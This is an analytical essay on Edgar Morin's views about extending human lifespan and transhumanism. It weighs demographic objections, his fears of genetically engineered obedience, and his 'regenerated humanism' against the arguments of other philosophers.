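Morin's best objection is that people with a life expectancy of 500 or 600 years would create a demographic bottleneck and have to stop having so many children. He thinks new ideas always come with new generations, so a humanity that escaped death for too long would also go without what life brings, including the love of children and the family relationships that matter so much to people.

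In a stable population of 1,000, births equal deaths, so the number of births per year is 1,000 divided by the lifespan. The last column assumes that nobody dies in childhood.

| Lifespan in years | Births per year | Children under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12.5 | 225 |
| 120 | 8.3 | 150 |
| 150 | 6.7 | 120 |
| 500 | 2 | 36 |

The alternative is a growing population. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* models population growth as the birth rate minus the death rate. If people lived to 500 on average but still had 12.5 births a year per 1,000 people, the population would grow by just over 1% a year and double about every 66 years.

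Diéguez has similar worries. He expects very strict birth control, with one generation occupying the planet more or less permanently. In his view, family ties would weaken, because after a few centuries people's children would be like strangers to them. He also thinks people with so much experience would become less adventurous and perhaps less creative, and describes the result as a society of young people with the minds of pensioners.

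Defenders of life extension have a good reply to the objection about the love of children. In a stable population each couple has about two children on average, however long people live, so nobody has to give up being a parent. But twenty years spent raising children is a quarter of an 80-year life and only 4% of a 500-year one, and for the rest of that longer life there would be few other people's children around.

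They can also say that crowding is the wrong worry. *Long-term population projections* estimates that about 120 billion people have been born so far, and that the total would never exceed about 150 billion if fertility stays below replacement level. Births would dwindle in that case even if nobody lived any longer. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* treats longer life as a remedy for a shrinking population. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the UN expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. Immediately raising fertility to replacement level would increase the 2050 figure to 5.9 million, while lowering death rates to Japan's would increase it to 6.3 million. In at least 28 countries and territories, lower death rates would likewise reduce population loss more than higher fertility would.

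These figures are about living as long as the Japanese, though, not about living to 500. They also address only half of Morin's objection. He worried about where new ideas would come from, and if few children are born anyway, very long lives would make the young an even smaller minority.

Ferry argues that people can keep renewing themselves. He sees no reason for education to stop at any age, but thinks old age blocks it by taking away the strength and intelligence that people spent their lives acquiring. People die, he says, just as they are starting to be a little less stupid. Morin made much the same point when he said that maturity arrives only at fifty.

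In his conversation with Mazzeo, Morin remarks that very little experience passes from one generation to the next. This is another argument for Ferry's side, although Morin does not use it as one. In the 1920s disillusioned communists published accounts of what they had seen, but a new generation joined the party in the 1930s. Morin himself joined during the war, left, and wrote his own account. New generations bring new ideas, but they also repeat old mistakes, and a population with longer memories might repeat fewer of them.

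The disagreement depends on why people tend to become less original with age. If the cause is that their brains deteriorate, treatments that kept their brains youthful would help, but if it is that they have made up their minds, another four hundred years would probably make them even less original. Among people his own age, Morin had seen some who stayed very young and others who lost their curiosity, which he thought was hard to get back.

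This objection applies to both immortality and amortality. It is strongest against immortality, because in a world of limited size, people who never died would eventually have to stop having children. But it also applies to Morin's own wish for a longer life. In a stable population, a lifespan of 120 years instead of 80 would cut births by a third. Morin says that new generations must still be able to "proliferate", but they could not do so as they do now.

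### Why stop at 120?

If births fall gradually with each extra year of life, nothing special happens at 120. Diéguez raises a related difficulty in an interview with Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. He thinks very few people would want to live indefinitely, but almost nobody of any age wants to die soon. Someone who feels that way every year ends up wanting to live indefinitely, so Morin, if healthy at 119, might well have wanted to reach 130.

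Mazzeo invites Morin to set a limit by arguing that a very long life becomes unbearable, mentioning the people in *Gulliver's Travels* who cannot die and a Michel Houellebecq novel in which the twenty-fifth in a line of clones decides to end his life. Morin doesn't take this up. Swift's immortals would not have helped him much, because they are miserable mainly from growing ever older and frailer, and Morin was talking about people who stay young. Diéguez thinks immortality is impossible, so he sees little practical point in debating whether it would be boring, but he would welcome a few extra decades.

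Morin leans towards letting people choose when to die rather than setting a limit on lifespan. He suggests that people may one day be able to regulate death and choose it when they feel they have lived long enough, and he asks only for the possibility of reaching 120. Ferry could agree with this. The problem with relying on choice is that people deciding whether to live another fifty years would not have to consider the children who would otherwise have been born.

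For this reason Morin said that society would have to reorganise around longer lives, and he admitted that paying for pensions and health insurance would be difficult in an economic crisis. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 has three years of work for each year of retirement. To keep that ratio, someone who lived to 120 would have to work until 95. This would be cruel if people spent the extra years frail, but Morin wanted them to stay in youthful condition, and he was still publishing books at a hundred.

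## Did Morin see the augmented human as a flight from the human condition?

Morin wrote at length about postponing death, which need not involve enhancing the mind. He said much less about changing people in other ways, and what he did say comes mostly from interviews on wider subjects.

The idea that Morin saw the augmented human as a "flight from the human condition" is an interpretation. Neither that phrase nor *homme augmenté* appears in his 2014 conversation with Mazzeo, his two main statements on transhumanism from 2020, or an article he published in 2024. The interpretation fits his theory of death quite well, but it fits his remarks on enhancement less well because those are largely about who would control the technology and whether anyone would be wise enough to use it.

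### From "superhumanity" to "euphoric madness"

Morin took enhancement seriously in 2014. In Morin and Mazzeo, he said biologists could already mix animal genes to make hybrids and might one day work on human genes to create a "superhumanity", perhaps with better brains. He did not expect people to be given wings, since they are a bit too heavy to fly. He noted that the idea of altering humans horrifies many people, especially Catholics, who cannot accept that anyone should alter God's work.

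Morin himself feared that a new totalitarian power in control of genetics and medicine might use them to make completely subservient people, content to live in slavery. Unlike most tyrants, it would not have to worry about its subjects wanting freedom. The scenario is close to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state conditions embryos and children to like the place it has assigned them.

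Engineering obedient slaves is a remote danger, at least by way of genes. A trait like obedience depends on upbringing and on a great many genes, each with a tiny effect. Even a state that could alter every newborn would need forty years to reach half of a stable population with a lifespan of eighty, and dictators have quicker ways to make people obey. But Morin is right that anyone who learns how to raise human abilities will probably also learn how to lower them. The slaves in his example are not fleeing the human condition, though, because somebody else has changed them.

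In *Penser global* (2015), Morin wanted the biological, technical and computing "metamorphosis" to be guided rather than halted. He wrote that it above all needs an ethical, cultural and social metamorphosis to accompany, regulate, control and guide it, a sentence De Vulpian and Dupoux-Couturier use as an epigraph in *Homo sapiens à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*. Morin had explained the term in *Éloge de la métamorphose*, a 2010 article in Le Monde. A caterpillar destroys itself in the chrysalis and rebuilds itself as a butterfly, which is both a different creature and the same one. Since Morin used this as his image of good change, he can't have thought that all radical change is a betrayal.

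His tone was much harsher in April 2020, when he was 98 and the pandemic had confined him to his flat in Montpellier. In Truong's *Edgar Morin*, an interview for Le Monde, he attacks the "euphoric madness" of transhumanism. He says it takes two myths to their extreme by predicting that people will become immortal and control everything through artificial intelligence. The myths are that progress is historically necessary and that humans can master both nature and their own destiny. Morin replies that humans are both players and played with, both powerful and feeble. By that spring, for example, the aeroplanes that let people cross the world in a day had also carried the virus across it. He then repeats his points about accidents and microbes, but still allows that science may delay death from ageing.

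Two months later, Morin told the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament that since the eighteenth century people had believed humanity's mission was to master nature and its own destiny (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, en visioconférence, de M. Edgar Morin, philosophe et sociologue*, 2020). With transhumanism, he said, they hoped even to abolish death and travel through the cosmos. He called this a false myth, because humans are part of living nature and whatever they do to crush it crushes them too.

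Morin was right to connect the ambition to master nature with the ambition to overcome old age, but their history goes back further than he said. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes hoped that science would make people like masters and possessors of nature, and added that it might even free them from the weakness of old age.

Morin was less fair to transhumanists. The Transhumanist Declaration warns of serious risks from the misuse of new technologies. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who helped found the World Transhumanist Association, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) about the danger that people will fail to control artificial intelligence. Morin's description better suits Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects people to merge with machines and live indefinitely.

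Artificial intelligence is a minor topic in these discussions. It appears in a single clause about transhumanism in the Le Monde interview and not at all in the hearing. In 2014 Morin told Mazzeo that people might one day build intelligent robots, perhaps even conscious ones, like those in science fiction films. He mentioned them only to show that biology and technology were developing in every direction without coordination.

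### Why better brains might not help

These remarks draw on an idea from *Le paradigme perdu* (1973), where Morin argued that *Homo sapiens*, the wise human, is also *Homo demens*, the mad one. People imagine things that do not exist, and they love, worship and kill because of them. He thought this disorder belongs to the same large, unstable brain that produces reason, so nobody can remove it and keep the reason. He held this idea to the end of his life. In an article for La Repubblica, Morin (2024) calls each person a particle in the "incredible adventure" of *Homo sapiens-demens*.

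If he is right, making people cleverer will not necessarily make them saner. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak provide some evidence for this in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), where they found that intelligent people are about as prone as anyone else to favour arguments for what they already believe. But Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) found that Swedish men who scored higher on ability tests for military service were less likely to be convicted of violent crimes. This counts against the idea that reason and madness always grow together, though it does not show that raising someone's intelligence would make him more peaceful.

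Morin also argued that power is growing faster than wisdom. He told Mazzeo that humanity has no control over itself and no wisdom about its own destiny. At the 2020 hearing, a deputy reminded him of his old remark that science, technology and the economy are the three engines of globalisation, and that it has no pilot. Morin stood by it, and said that what politics there was mostly consisted of letting the economy dominate. On this view, better brains would make science, technology and the economy more powerful without putting anyone in control of globalisation.

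This is the best part of his argument, but it doesn't have to lead to his conclusion. If people lack wisdom, it is odd to rule out enhancing it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from much the same premise in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools and can't cope with nuclear weapons and climate change. They conclude that scientists should look for biological ways to make people more moral.

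Morin's remarks suggest two answers. The first is that a drug for moral improvement could produce contented slaves, because a government that had one would be tempted to count obedience as a virtue. This is a strong objection to compulsory treatment, but a weaker one to treatment that people choose for themselves. The second is that nobody could remove the madness without also removing love and poetry. This is much more doubtful, because many people write poems without hurting anyone.

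His last claim is that to promise total control is to deny uncertainty and death. He liked to say "expect the unexpected", and he complained to Le Monde that people were still predicting 2025 and 2050 when they could not understand 2020. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises immortality by a certain date, but it is an objection to the forecast rather than to augmentation itself. A woman with an implant that improves her memory can still know that she will die and that she can't predict next year.

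### How far the "flight" reading holds

The wording closest to "flight" also comes from the Le Monde interview. Morin told Truong that great works of art make us "look our human destiny in the face", whereas "Pascalian diversion" turns us away from our truths. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people hunt, gamble and seek high office mainly to avoid thinking about their own death. Morin was talking about everyday life and what the lockdown might teach people about it. He had discussed transhumanism two answers earlier and did not connect the two subjects, so applying the idea of diversion to a billionaire who pays for immortality research would go beyond what he said there.

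*L'homme et la mort* offers better support for this view, because in it Morin traces the belief in immortality to the horror of death. When he admitted in 1970 that his own hopes for science were one more myth, he meant that a scientific programme could serve the same purpose as belief in ghosts or resurrection. Applying this to transhumanism only extends what Morin said about himself.

However, the fear of death doesn't explain every kind of enhancement. It explains why someone might want to live for a thousand years or upload their mind to a computer, but it doesn't obviously explain why someone would want to see in the dark or learn Chinese in a month.

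The same book raises another problem for this reading, because Morin held in 1951 that the aspiration to immortality is exactly what separates humans from animals. In that case, wanting to escape the human condition is a normal part of it, and transhumanists are behaving like everybody else. In 1970 Morin himself still hoped for a "metanthrope" beyond the present species. He can consistently call transhumanists deluded about what they can achieve, but can hardly claim that the wish makes them less human.

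### Have people always been augmented?

Some defenders of enhancement go further and say that people have always altered themselves. Longo, an Italian information theorist, writes that humans have always been "post-human" because they have always combined themselves with plants, animals, foods, drugs and now machines. Their tools change them in turn. On this view, glasses and coffee already augment people, and arguably so does being able to read.

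Morin argued in *Le paradigme perdu* that tools, language and culture helped to shape the brain that made them. On his own account, human beings were never finished, so he could not easily object that technology would spoil a finished form.

Transhumanism does not have to mean mastery over nature. The biologist Julian Huxley, who made the word known in 1957, wanted a partnership between humanity and nature, with humanity in the lead. Morin told the deputies that people should look for a way to cooperate with the planet instead of dominating it. The two differ over who leads, but Huxley's view is far from the euphoric madness that Morin describes.

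In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, a sympathetic account of transhumanism, the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (2013) leaves aside people who reject enhancement absolutely, for theological or metaphysical reasons. He examines the ethical, social and political objections of those who basically share the transhumanist spirit. Morin did not share that spirit in 2020, but his fear of a totalitarian state is an objection of this kind, because someone can worry about a dictator using enhancement without thinking it wrong in itself.

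This reply answers the charge that enhancement is inhuman, but a long history doesn't show that any particular enhancement is a good idea, any more than it justifies war. Longo also points out that the change has become deliberate. The first people to cook their food were not trying to redesign the species, whereas a company that edits embryos would be choosing what its customers' children are like. The more deliberate the change, the more it matters who makes the choice, which is the question Morin raised in 2014.

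### Does the motive matter?

Even if the flight reading is correct and people want to be augmented because they can't bear being mortal and limited, it doesn't follow that augmentation harms them. Whether an enhancement is harmful depends on what it does, not on why someone wants it. A man who gets vaccinated because he is terrified of death is as well protected as his calm neighbour. A soldier with no illusions about his mortality might take a stimulant on orders and ruin his health.

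Morin could answer that a false belief in mastery makes people careless. If they expect technology to solve everything, they may neglect hospitals or the natural world, which would be a real harm. Morin told the deputies that there had been a kind of pride in the 1960s hopes of defeating microbes.

But his own account of what went wrong in France in 2020 barely supports it. He told Truong that the country had run out of masks and ventilators because it had replaced stockpiles with just-in-time supply, and because successive governments had cut hospital budgets to save money. Governments can make both decisions without believing that people will live forever. Morin credited only Bill Gates with predicting the danger. Gates had warned in a 2015 talk, which Morin dates to 2012, that the world was not ready for an epidemic. Gates is not a transhumanist, but few people have more faith in technology,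 and that faith did not stop him from seeing how vulnerable everyone was.

The motive may still matter for deciding what to fund. A rich man afraid of dying may fund anti-ageing start-ups when mosquito nets would save more lives. That is a good reason to criticise his spending, but not a reason to think the treatments would be bad for the people who took them.

### Regenerated humanism

Morin called his alternative a regenerated humanism. In *Les deux humanismes*, a 2015 article in Le Monde diplomatique, he separated two ideas that are usually both called humanism. The first makes humanity a kind of god whose task is to master nature, and he wanted to drop it. He wanted to keep and add to the second, which is respect for every human being. He traced it to Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist who regarded all men as his compatriots.

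Morin told the Assemblée nationale that it is not enough to respect everyone whatever their identity, and that people must also recognise that they share one destiny and belong to one adventure, whose end nobody knows. He had given a darker version in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), written with Anne Brigitte Kern, where he says that people should be brothers because they are lost, not because they are going to be saved. Transhumanism in its boldest form offers to save them. Morin thought that neither God nor science would do so, and that this was a reason for people to look after one another.

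In practice, Morin wanted to reform society. In a 2024 article, he calls for small farms, durable goods, neighbourhood "houses of solidarity" and a slower pace of life, with time for festivals and the arts. He complains that the pursuit of profit "robotises" workers and gives them burn-out, and argues that firms would do better by making full use of their employees' personalities and sense of responsibility. The article does not mention transhumanism, but Morin would help tired workers by changing their jobs rather than by improving the workers themselves, as a transhumanist might.

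Nicolas Le Dévédec, a sociologist at HEC Montréal, makes this contrast the centre of his critique. He argues in *La société de l'amélioration* (2015) that Enlightenment thinkers such as Rousseau saw human beings as perfectible and hoped to improve their lives through politics. Transhumanists, he says, keep the idea of improvement but apply it to bodies and brains, so that people adapt to society as it is. The two replies above do little to weaken his argument, which doesn't rely on Morin's claims about madness or the fear of death. He can agree that people have always altered themselves, and he doesn't need to guess at anyone's motives. A stronger objection is that people can pursue both kinds of improvement, since a night nurse might want shorter shifts and also a safe drug that keeps her alert.

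Morin's humanism gives less help with a case like hers. It is clearest about access. If only the rich could afford better brains, people would share a destiny much less than they do now. It leaves open whether a memory implant that everyone could afford would be good. Morin did suggest who might discuss such questions. In 2014 he praised ethics committees for bringing together people of different philosophies and religions, though he was thinking of dying patients and how long doctors should prolong life. In 2020 he proposed a world "council of consciences", with Pope Francis among its members, which would have influence but no power. Morin answered several questions at the same hearing, but not the one from the deputy Jean-Louis Bourlanges, who told him that his colleagues deeply agreed with him but found it very hard to know what to do, and asked where they should begin.
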